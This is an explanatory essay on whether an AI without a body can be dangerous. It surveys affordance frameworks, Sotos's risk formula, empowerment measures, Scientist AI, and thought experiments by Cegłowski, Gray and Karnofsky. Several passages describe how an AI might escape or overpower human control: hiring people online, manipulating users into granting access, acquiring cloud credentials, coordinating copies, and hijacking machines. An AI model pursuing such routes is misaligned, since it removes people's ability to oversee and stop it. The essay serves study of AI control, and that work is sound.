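# Can an AI that has no body be dangerous? The comparison of AI and robots to a brain and its arm

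## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer program, and a program changes the world only through something outside itself, such as a screen that somebody reads, a network connection or a machine that takes its commands. Most AI systems today are disembodied, meaning that they have no body of their own. They write text, run code and operate other software. Newcomers to the risks of AI often start by asking whether such a system could do serious harm, and people who have studied the subject for years still disagree about the answer.

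People new to the debate tend to reason that machines "don't have arms and legs so they can't hurt us", according to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post on how AI might overpower humanity. Ordinary experience supports this view. When a laptop crashes, its owner loses an afternoon's work, and anyone who distrusts the laptop can switch it off.

Comparing an AI to a brain and a robot to an arm makes this argument more precise. A brain can plan every muscle movement in a punch, but it can't throw the punch without an arm, and making the brain cleverer doesn't help. People who reason this way apply the comparison to grander predictions. A program may work out how to colonise another planet or remake the Earth's environment, but the plan alone has no physical effect, and on this view anyone who talks as if it did has confused thinking with doing.

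### Three claims that run together

The comparison can stand for at least three claims, and people on both sides of the argument slip between them:

1. An AI with no output at all can do no harm.
2. An AI with no robot body can do no harm.
3. What an AI can act through limits its power at any moment.

An AI with no output can do no harm, almost by definition. Harming somebody means changing something outside oneself, and an output is any route by which a program makes such a change. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) compares a mind with no output to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost wholly paralysed. (A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking.) A computer does still draw electricity and give off heat whatever it computes, but Sotos sets those effects aside, as would most people who make the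 objection.

This covers few systems. Even an AI sealed in a machine with no network connection has an output if engineers read its answers on a monitor, because they may act on what they read. To remove that output, they would have to stop reading the answers, and hardly anyone would pay to build and run a machine whose results nobody sees.

The claim about robot bodies does not follow from any of this, because the objection changes the meaning of "arm" partway through. It says that a brain without an arm moves nothing, that this AI has no arm, and that this AI therefore moves nothing. The conclusion follows only if "arm" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true. The first premise is true only if "arm" covers every means by which a brain acts on the world, including the voice, since a general who cannot use his arms can still order an attack. In that sense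 a chatbot has an arm, because its output counts as one. The second premise is true of a chatbot only if "arm" means a robot, and in that sense the first premise is false.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss this objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* under the heading "AI Has No Body". They treat a body as one of several channels of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and the people who operate things. They grant that a model with no tools has fewer ways to act directly, but it can still cause harm indirectly if a well-meaning user follows a mistaken recommendation or another program carries out its output without checking it.

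This refutes the claim only as worded. One patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice is enough to disprove "can do no harm". But most people on either side care about harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic, and a wrong dose is no evidence about that. The point about the word "arm" does not refute the more modest claim that an AI with no robot body can do no *great* harm, which needs facts to settle it. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an influential output does not establish a catastrophe, and that every step from the output to the disaster needs its own evidence.

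Both sides can accept that an AI's power at any moment depends on what it can act through. This is what remains of the brain-and-arm comparison once "arm" has its wide meaning. A program that has worked out how to build a bridge still needs some means of building it. Someone who arrives in a foreign city with a telephone and no money can do very little on the first day, but this tells us almost nothing about what they can do after a year. An AI's means of action can likewise grow, because the people who run it may widen its role, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, or it may use the access it has to obtain more. Its means can also shrink, if someone cuts off the access and keeps it cut off. The limit is real on any given day, but it does not determine whether it will change over hours, years or decades.

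### Effector, capability, affordance

An effector is anything through which a mind or a program changes the world. Physiologists use the word for a muscle or gland that carries out a command from the nervous system, and engineers call the gripper on a robot arm an "end effector". The broad definition also includes motors, messages and hired people. Hired people fit the comparison with an arm less well, because they can ask what the job is for or refuse it.

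A capability is what an AI system could do if it had suitable access and tools. Affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a particular system has in a particular setting. The distinction and the quoted definition come from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal for inspecting AI systems by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation in London. The framework starts from a system's effects on the world and works back to their causes. The effects come from what the system does, which depends partly on its capabilities and partly on its affordances. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, adopted the definition of affordances in their Loss of Control Playbook, a guide for officials preparing for the possibility that people lose the ability to direct or stop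 an AI system.

Suppose two firms install the same language model, a program trained to produce text. A law firm runs its copy on a computer with no network connection, where it summarises old contracts for a single clerk. The other firm gives its copy an email account and a login with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. Both copies have the capability to write a persuasive letter to a stranger, but only the second can send one. The law firm's copy has only one significant affordance, the clerk who reads its summaries. Stix and colleagues also use email and cloud access as examples, and they observe that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage the credentials could give itself more resources or raise its own level of access.

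Effectors and affordances overlap but are not the same. A water pump is an effector for whoever controls it, but it is an affordance of an AI system only if the system has some connection to it. Affordances also include things that change nothing by themselves, such as a database the system can search.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability by how much access each assumes. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities include those, plus whatever it could do after using its present affordances to obtain others. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. A trained model that is in storage and not loaded onto a running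 computer has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability to act as a chatbot, so it is about as close as a real AI comes to having no output.

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate a reachable capability with arithmetic. A model such as GPT-4, released in 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator page and get the sum right. The model itself hasn't changed, but it has used one affordance, web browsing, to reach another, the calculator. More affordances leave a system's absolute capabilities the same and enlarge the other two sets, so Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever somebody proposes to give an AI system more access, even if the system itself stays the same.

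In these terms, the limit on an AI's power at a given moment is a limit on its contextual capabilities, and much of the dispute about speed concerns its reachable capabilities. These don't cover the whole dispute, because they include only the affordances a system could make available from its current position, and owners grant much new access because it is convenient. Persuasion falls between the two. Stix and colleagues advise officials to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances, in which case the system would be partly responsible for access that appeared to be freely given.

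Stix and colleagues add the term "permission" for what a system is authorised to do with its access. An AI system may be connected to a social media site and able to read posts there, but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but be unable to do so because it has no connection to the site. Permissions limit what a disembodied AI could do only as far as something enforces them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation, and that a written restriction works only when procedures and technical controls support it.

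Sharkey and colleagues use a separate term, propensity, for what an AI system is inclined to do. Their example is a chatbot that can produce harmful text but usually declines. The objection that an AI without a body can't be dangerous is only about ability. If the objection is right, an AI's inclinations hardly matter, because a hostile brain with no arm is as harmless as a friendly one. Refuting it would not settle what AI systems are inclined to do.

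### Powerful AI without a body

Some of the people who worry most about AI include the lack of a body in their definitions. One of them is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. This system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and has every interface available to a person who works remotely, from a keyboard and mouse to the internet. It has no physical embodiment beyond its presence on a screen, but it can "control existing physical tools, robots, or laboratory equipment" through the computer it runs on, and might in theory design new ones for its own use. It may think at ten to a hundred times human speed and still have to wait for the physical world to respond.

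Amodei's powerful AI therefore has no arm in the narrow sense but many in the wide sense. The definition is not evidence that such a system will exist or that its connections would be good enough to do serious damage. But since the system has no body by definition, a sceptic who thinks it is harmless can't just point out that it lacks one. The sceptic has to show that its connections to the world are too few, too weak or too easy to cut.

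The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the most careful version of the objection in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023). He grants that machines may come to match or exceed human thinking, but argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski has made a similar point in a talk, using an example about Stephen Hawking and a cat. Lee does not conclude that a disembodied AI will always be safe. He expects any takeover to be gradual, lasting decades, and wants people to use that time to keep power plants, factories and military hardware under human control. One commenter under the *Stuxnet* post similarly argued that human control of dangerous end effectors would stop the story before its last step.

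Those who reject the objection tend to think that a network connection already gives an AI most of what it would need. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* lists the fixation on robots as a misconception and says that a superhuman intelligence with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly write that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation", on the page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei, who is critical of predictions of certain doom, calls the missing body the best possible counterargument to the fear that AI could seize power. He answers that an AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal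 on behalf of others they have never met.

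## The argument as a model: a mind and the systems it drives

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, has turned the brain-and-arm comparison into a quantitative model. He calls a mind a "central system". His term for an effector is "peripheral system", meaning anything the mind uses to alter the world. The central system can be a person, a program, or a person working with a program. At one extreme, a locked-in patient is a central system with no peripheral systems.

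Sotos counts words as a peripheral system. His medical reason is that loss of speech is part of what locks the patient in. He also gives a historical reason, that Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* helped bring about the American Revolution.

At the other extreme, some effectors have little or no mind behind them. Sotos treats an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs as a peripheral system whose central system has zero intelligence. Snakes have tiny brains, yet they bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand. He concludes that the danger comes far more from the effector than from the mind.

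Sotos's main human example is Joseph Stalin, who was not a superintelligence but killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos says that the same brain in Switzerland could not have done it. That is surely right about those two years, but it leaves out how Stalin gained the apparatus, through years of manoeuvring inside the party. Switzerland is also a poor choice for the example, because Lenin was living there in exile at the start of 1917, with few effectors beyond his writing, and was running Russia's government by the end of the year.

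Sotos advises assuming the worst about the mind and limiting what anyone can do with the dangerous systems it might control. The United States has spent decades on safeguards that stop an unauthorised person from launching its nuclear weapons. The systems that supply food, water and energy have no comparable protection, although many of them are on the internet. If people secured those too, a new machine with Stalin's inclinations would have less power to do harm, as Stalin would have had in Switzerland.

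He also thinks this could work against a mind much cleverer than ours. A brilliant plan may need things that don't exist yet, such as the DNA sequence of every living person or a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world. People can interfere while the machine waits for those things to exist.

Sotos still disagrees with those who think a disembodied AI is harmless. He expects a superintelligence to have several ways of ending civilisation available from the moment it appears, because people have already built them. But he claims that it would add little to the danger those effectors already pose under human control, and he offers a formula to support this.

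### What one more actor adds

Suppose that N people or machines are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that one of them gets through a year without doing it is 1 − P. The chance that all N of them get through y years is (1 − P) multiplied by itself Ny times. Setting that equal to one half and solving for y gives the civilisation's median lifetime. Sotos calls it the LD50, for "lethal duration", a play on the toxicologist's lethal dose:

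LD50 = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists (N) who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year (P), and gets a median of 231 years until one of them does. Adding a superintelligence with the same P raises N by one and lowers the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence lowers it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N, so each addition matters less when more people can already end civilisation.

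A superintelligence might be more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos accounts for this by counting an actor with k times the usual probability P as k ordinary actors. The approximation works as long as no actor's P is above about 0.1. An AI a hundred times as dangerous as a biologist is then equivalent to a hundred more biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". By his formula, they would shorten civilization's expected lifespan by about seven and a half years.

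He then takes a far more hostile AI. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study threats to humanity gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to the worriers, Sotos raises this to 5% *a year*, which is 50,000 times the biologists' figure. His appendix has an equation for actors with unequal probabilities, and with 3,000 biologists and this one AI it gives:

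ln(0.5) / (3,000 × ln(0.999999) + ln(0.95)) ≈ 12.8 years

So the median falls from 231 years to about 13. The AI by itself, in a world with no dangerous biologists, would give 13.5 years, which means that in this case it is the 3,000 people who hardly matter. The same equation with other numbers of people gives:

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the AI | Loss from an AI as dangerous as one person | Median lifetime with an AI at 5% a year |
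|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured P for a biologist or for a machine that doesn't exist, and 5% a year is a deliberately high guess. If we spread the survey's 5% evenly over the 92 years to 2100, the AI shortens the 231 years to about 195. But the test does show that the model doesn't make superintelligence unimportant. The answer depends on P, which covers both whether an actor could end civilisation and whether it would, so two minds with identical effectors can have very different values of P.

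Sotos's paper gives another example, without AI. He counts 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars and supposes that each could pay for a civilisation-ending plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year, the median time until civilisation ended would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15% chance, the median would be 4.2 years.

### Sooner, and never more than one

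In a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks or recruits people into making it. Sotos thinks it misguided to worry about that today, because malicious people could do the same thing sooner with "savant" software. He uses the term for software that far exceeds people in one or a few fields, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He adds that a biological savant *must* come before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to be good at everything, including biology.

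That last step doesn't follow. The definition shows only that the savant can't come later. One general system might become excellent at biology and much else in the same year. Even if human misuse does come first, that is a reason to deal with it first, but it doesn't make the later danger smaller.

A probability also can't exceed one. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even the most murderous AI could add only one percentage point. As Sotos puts it, "No superintelligence can bring more risk than humans leave open". This is true, but the AI adds so little here only because the existing risk is so high. In his example with 3,000 biologists, the risk over 20 years is about 6%, and the AI, at 5% a year, would raise it to 66%.

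The ceiling does matter with 180,000 people, Sotos's count of those who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The 20-year risk is then 97% even without AI. But publishing five papers is a loose test of who could end civilisation, and Sotos admits that this part of his paper is speculative. Civilisation has already outlived the median of just under four years that he calculated from this figure in August 2021, though his formula gave that about a two in five chance, so it tells us little. Relying on the ceiling is also awkward, because following his advice to reduce the human risk leaves more room for an AI to add to it.

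### Copies, combinations and inventions

The formula also counts the AI as one actor, which may be wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a proposal for a safer kind of AI, that an AI can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. They add that millions of copies could work together and communicate much faster than people do. If a million copies counted as a million independent actors, each no more dangerous than one of Sotos's biologists, the median would be about eight months.

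The copies wouldn't be independent, however. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that systems sharing a model, data or instructions can make the same errors together. If every copy makes the same choice, a million of them are closer to one actor with one P than to a million separate chances of disaster. But that actor can divide up a job that a single copy could never finish, which would raise its P. The formula was built for people who don't coordinate, so neither one nor a million is the right number to put into it.

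Combinations of effectors cause a similar problem. Sotos adds up the people who can trigger each kind of catastrophe, and a sum of separate risks can't give extra weight to an actor who could use several kinds together. He does remark that heads of government and military leaders may have many peripheral systems, and he cites work on how the failure of several essential systems at once can make a disaster worse.

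A hostile AI might also use effectors that nobody has built yet. The last row of Sotos's chart of threats to civilisation is "New Inventions", which begins only when a malevolent superintelligence exists. He argues that such a machine wouldn't need to invent anything while people leave the existing weapons and laboratories poorly guarded. This is fair today, but it gets weaker the more people do what he recommends, since a hostile AI would have to look for something new if laboratories were well guarded. His point about delay would then be the better defence, because the AI would have to build any new effector using the ones it already had.

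### Measuring reach in bits

A measure of what a mind can affect, regardless of what it wants, would be useful. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one for animals, robots and simulated creatures. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own later sensor readings.

The idea comes from the theory of communication. Treat the agent as a sender, its actions as the signal, and whatever its sensors pick up some steps later as the received message. The mutual information between the two, I(A; S), is how much the later reading S reveals, on average, about which actions A the agent took. That amount depends on how often the agent chooses each action, so empowerment takes the highest value that any pattern of choices could produce:

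empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, show that when each action has one certain result, the calculation reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

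An AI sealed in a computer with no output has 0 bits, however clever it is. Its later readings from outside are the same whatever it computes, so there is only one outcome, and the logarithm of one is zero. If the AI is connected to two lamps that it can see and switch on or off, it can reliably produce four different outcomes. The base-2 logarithm of four is 2, so it has 2 bits. A cleverer program connected to the same two lamps also has 2 bits.

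Having many actions doesn't help an agent if they all do the same thing. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent with a hundred possible actions that all have the same result has zero empowerment. If one of the hundred has a different result, the agent can choose between two outcomes and has 1 bit of empowerment.

Capacity also depends on reliability, which makes it a useful measure when the effector is a person. Suppose an AI can ask somebody to do either of two things and can see which one gets done. If the person always complies, the capacity is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.53 bits if the person does the opposite one time in ten, and to zero if the person ignores the request and tosses a coin.

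Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. On a large open grid, a piece that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions at each step can be on any of 5 squares after one step and any of 61 after five. Its empowerment rises from 2.3 bits to 5.9 without a new effector or a new kind of move.

Bits are a poor measure of harm, however. A program that can choose among 1,024 desktop backgrounds has 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only open a dam or leave it shut has 1, though it could do far more harm. Klyubin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an animal in total darkness can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not reward, and possibility is only part of what makes a system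 dangerous.

A related problem arises when people want an AI to increase human power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment can choose controls that affect a huge number of irrelevant details over controls that would let the person achieve every goal they might have. This can happen because the measure of empowerment doesn't include anybody's goals.

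Empowerment can also miss harm entirely, because it counts only the effects that reach the agent's own sensors. If an AI sends a ruinous message and never receives any sign of the result, the harm adds nothing to its measured empowerment. Some later researchers have replaced the agent's sensors with the full state of the world, but then somebody has to decide which differences in the world to count.

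*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The paper estimates how much each agent's actual choices influenced what happened later, a measure it calls effective empowerment. This is closer to what an agent does with its effectors, whereas the original measure is the most it could do with them.

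In one test, agents moved around a small grid with boxes they could push. When Song and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the grid and the available moves stayed the same. An agent's effectors set the maximum influence it can have, and how close it gets to that maximum depends on how well it thinks. Nearly all of these agents' influence came from using their "arms" well, though Sotos may be right that the effector matters more in the case of an asteroid.

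In another test, an agent acquired an effector. Song and colleagues altered a website for managing an online shop so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it had a memory of the previous step, but never without that memory. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, but the method only approximates it. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could watch for such jumps in the score to catch an agent gaining access that nobody meant it to have.

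The influence measure would be a rough monitor, judging by Song and colleagues' other results. One model, asked to do tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, went to real websites instead in 40% of its attempts. It scored high for influence while failing at the tasks. The measure also misses influence over people's beliefs and decisions, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, which is a large omission for an AI that acts mostly by talking to people.

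### Taking the effectors away

If an AI's power depends on what it can act through, one way to make it safe is to give it very few means of acting. Bengio and colleagues include this in their proposal, and they too use the locked-in patient as an example of somebody with no affordances, or means of acting. They say an AI needs three things to escape human control and do great harm: affordances, intelligence, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring them about. Each comes in degrees. They argue that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

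Their design, which they call Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but restricts the goals and the affordances, meaning the actions the system can take. It takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. They aim to train it so that each question has one correct probability, which would prevent it from choosing a reply for its effect on the reader. A real system would only approximate that ideal, and they treat the errors as a problem still to solve. They restrict both goals and affordances so that safety doesn't depend on a single barrier. For AI agents with a narrow job, such as driving a car or running the equipment in a drug-discovery laboratory, they suggest allowing only the actions that job requires.

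Bengio and colleagues describe how this could fail. Even an isolated AI could act through its operators. A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking what somebody with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again, which would make the user the arm. The researchers propose that another copy of the system should screen questions and answers for danger, and they say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

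They also warn against thinking of an internet connection as a narrow set of affordances, given what human hackers have done with one and how much of an organisation a leader can run remotely. Restricting affordances therefore rules out much of what people want AI agents for.

Sotos would guard dangerous equipment against every mind, whereas Bengio and colleagues would keep a particular mind away from it. Sotos's approach also stops human criminals, and it works against an AI whose builders took no precautions. Timothy B. Lee's proposal to keep people in charge of the physical world is similar. Both proposals are limited because people can only guard the effectors they have thought of. Limiting the AI's own connections covers effectors that nobody has thought of, but only for AI systems whose owners accept and follow the limits.

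### Where an arm is a poor model

Both approaches assume that an AI's effectors can change, and an arm is a misleading picture of them in this and other ways:

- People keep the arms they were born with. An AI can gain an effector by logging in to something, as the agent on the shopping site did, and its operators can add effectors or remove them.
- A healthy arm does what the brain tells it to. A hired person may refuse, misunderstand, ask for more money or call the police.
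- An arm belongs to one brain. Thousands of people and programs may share a cloud provider or a laboratory and give it conflicting instructions, while many copies of one AI may each use different effectors for the same purpose.
- An arm moves in a fraction of a second. A parcel takes days and a factory can take years.
- Nerves carry sensations back from the hand, so the brain knows what the hand has touched. An AI may send a message and never find out what came of it.
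- An arm stops when the brain does. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in a fragile enough system, one action could start a chain of failures that continues without any further involvement from the AI.

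## Hawking's cat, the dictator and the distant planet

Few people in this debate use formulas like Sotos's, and most argue from thought experiments. One of the best known, about Stephen Hawking and his cat, comes from *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb and posted on his website, Idle Words. He was arguing against Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, which warns that a machine could quickly become far more intelligent than people and take control from them.

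### Two cats, some emus and a desert island

The physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move and spoke through a computer. Suppose he wanted his cat to get into its carrier. He could predict the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he could do nothing. Cegłowski argues that an AI would start out in the same position, because it would run on a server and have to talk to people to achieve its goals. He adds that an AI much more intelligent than us might be no better at thinking like a person than we are at thinking like a cat.

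Matthew Gray replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He says that in a modern economy "an internet connection is enough". A program can trade shares, open an email account, hire freelancers, make phone calls, rent computers and copy itself onto them. To get a cat into a carrier, it could hire somebody through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

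Hawking could have done something similar by asking one of his nurses or assistants to pick up the cat. The example works only if nobody else is in the house. It fairly represents an AI that has no one to act for it, but it can't show how many people would act for an AI or what they would agree to do.

Gray also thinks people are much easier to influence than cats. People cooperate with strangers and act on abstract ideas, so someone who can communicate only by text can still persuade, hire or blackmail them. An AI would also have less trouble thinking like a person than Cegłowski suggests, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and no comparable record exists for cats. But people, unlike cats, can warn one another about a suspicious stranger.

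Cegłowski's second cat belongs to a burly Albert Einstein. If the cat resists, Einstein has to use force, which his intelligence doesn't help with. This goes further than the brain-and-arm objection, because Einstein has two good arms and may still lose to the cat. Gray answers that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards, and that designing and aiming a rifle are both mental tasks. The cat has a good chance only in a short fight against bare hands.

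The third example is the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski takes this as evidence that a cleverer side can lose even with an army. Gray replies that repeated contests favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. They can also give male mosquitoes a gene that makes them father only sons. The sons inherit the gene, and eventually there are too few females to keep the population going.

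Rats and mosquitoes are still everywhere, though, after thousands of years of human effort to get rid of them. A great advantage in intelligence evidently doesn't bring a quick victory, at least when the smarter side has other things to do and worries about side effects. Unlike the emus, which had no way to use the time they won, people who survived a first attack by an AI could disconnect computers and change the locks, so it would matter a great deal whether the first attempt failed.

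Cegłowski's last example of this kind is *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. The Professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group can't build a boat. Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again, because human ability is spread across a whole civilisation. Gray thinks Cegłowski has this backwards. A rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, who would share each new skill immediately and start with everything people have written down.

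This deals with the castaways' lack of colleagues and books, but not their lack of a chip factory, which is the main reason the designers would need centuries. Scott Alexander has a better answer in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He grants that lions would tear apart a single human with no materials to build anything, but says that an AI would have all of human civilisation to use. An AI with an internet connection would be in the castaways' position only if people cut it off, or if it got rid of the people who run the factories.

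Alexander's own example of what someone can do from a keyboard is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire after posting a design on an internet forum. This shows what is possible, but Alexander calls it a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer could do online. A lower bound would also have to hold for the millions of other people who have posted ideas on forums and earned nothing.

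### What a dictator has that an AI would need

A dictator is the usual example of somebody who does enormous harm without physical strength. Alexander cites Hitler, who took over most of a continent with the help of oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his AI research, made a similar comparison in May 2023, just after he left Google. He said in a television interview, Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, that by manipulating people "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". He also compared people facing a superintelligence to a two-year-old who has to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise he could refuse both. MIT Sloan, a business school, quotes him as saying that even if AIs can't pull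 levers, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

Hinton was presumably thinking of the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many people in that crowd had supported Donald Trump for years, and he was still president, so they weren't responding to a stranger. The invasion also didn't give anyone control of the government, since Congress met again that evening and finished counting the electoral votes overnight.

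The dictator does show that a harmful mind doesn't need muscles of its own, but he also has an office, a following and a police force, which give officials a reason to obey. An official who dislikes an order can weigh the downside of obeying against the penalty for refusing, multiplied by the chance of suffering that penalty. Under an established dictator the chance is high, because every official expects the others to enforce the order. If an unknown program emails the same order to the same official, the chance is close to zero. Hitler had a mass party with its own paramilitary force before he became chancellor, and Stalin, as we have seen, spent years gaining control of his party.

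An AI would need a substitute for all this. Money is the simplest, since contractors will work for a client they feel no loyalty to. But people who will deliver a parcel for a stranger may refuse to commit a crime for one, and they usually stop work when the money runs out. An AI could also use someone else's authority, by drafting the orders that a minister signs or by imitating the minister's voice. It would then control a real police force until somebody checked. Copies of the AI couldn't arrest anybody, but they could do the paperwork and surveillance for which a dictator needs thousands of people he can't fully trust.

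People might also give an AI influence without it scheming. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Such an AI is more like a royal adviser than a king, because it has influence only as long as officials follow its advice, and they can stop. We can't use the history of dictators to predict how readily officials would stop, because it includes no case of officials relying on software.

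### A planet at the other end of the internet

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines an enormous number of minds that are already on the same side, whereas a dictator is one person who has to win over many others. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) asks us to picture another planet full of highly skilled humans who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Their population rivals the Earth's and is growing fast. Karnofsky says we would be worried about them, so we should be equally worried about a large population of disembodied AIs.

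None of these AIs has to be a superintelligence. Karnofsky assumes only that each can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. The large number comes from the difference between the cost of training an AI system and the cost of running it. Once a company has trained the system, it can use the same computers to run copies:

number of copies for one year = computing power used in training / computing power needed to run one copy for a year

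Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that if such a system arrives around 2036, the company could run several hundred million copies. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on the ratio, because the company can run fewer copies if each one has to do a great deal of computing before it answers.

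Several hundred million copies is also far fewer than the Earth's population, and the number would have to double about four times to rival it. Karnofsky expects the AIs to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have, which takes only thinking and some computer time. He also expects them to earn money to buy or rent more hardware, which depends on people continuing to make and sell chips.

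Karnofsky assumes from the start that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to cooperate against us. That is true, but people who expect a balance of power doubt that the AIs would be willing to do this. If half of the distant planet's inhabitants were on our side, we would have billions of skilled allies, and the outcome might be different.

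The same premise also includes a motive, which Karnofsky openly leaves for later. He wants to establish first that such an attack could succeed, because he thinks anybody who accepts this should already be worried. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, as long as nobody treats the planet example as evidence that AIs would want to attack.

The planet's people also have their own farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth can switch them off, whereas AIs run on computers in buildings that people on Earth own. Karnofsky accepts that this dependence would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts that it would save us. AIs do have one advantage over the planet's people, because businesses are already connecting AIs to their accounts, software and machines.

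We could defend ourselves against the planet by cutting the cable, which would be easy on the first day. After its inhabitants had spent ten years writing our software and managing our money, cutting it would be very expensive, and many people would argue against it. So the thought experiment shows that a large, united and hostile workforce would be dangerous even if none of its members could set foot here. It doesn't show how large or united a population of AIs would be in reality, or how soon people would cut the cable.

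### Whether intelligence is power

Several of these examples rest on a broader claim, that intelligence is not the same as power. François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made this claim in a 2017 essay arguing against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. He wrote that exceptional intelligence doesn't by itself bring "proportionally exceptional power over your circumstances". If it did, he argued, people with extremely high IQs would solve the world's great problems and perhaps take over the world, but they don't. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little. Chollet concluded that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do.

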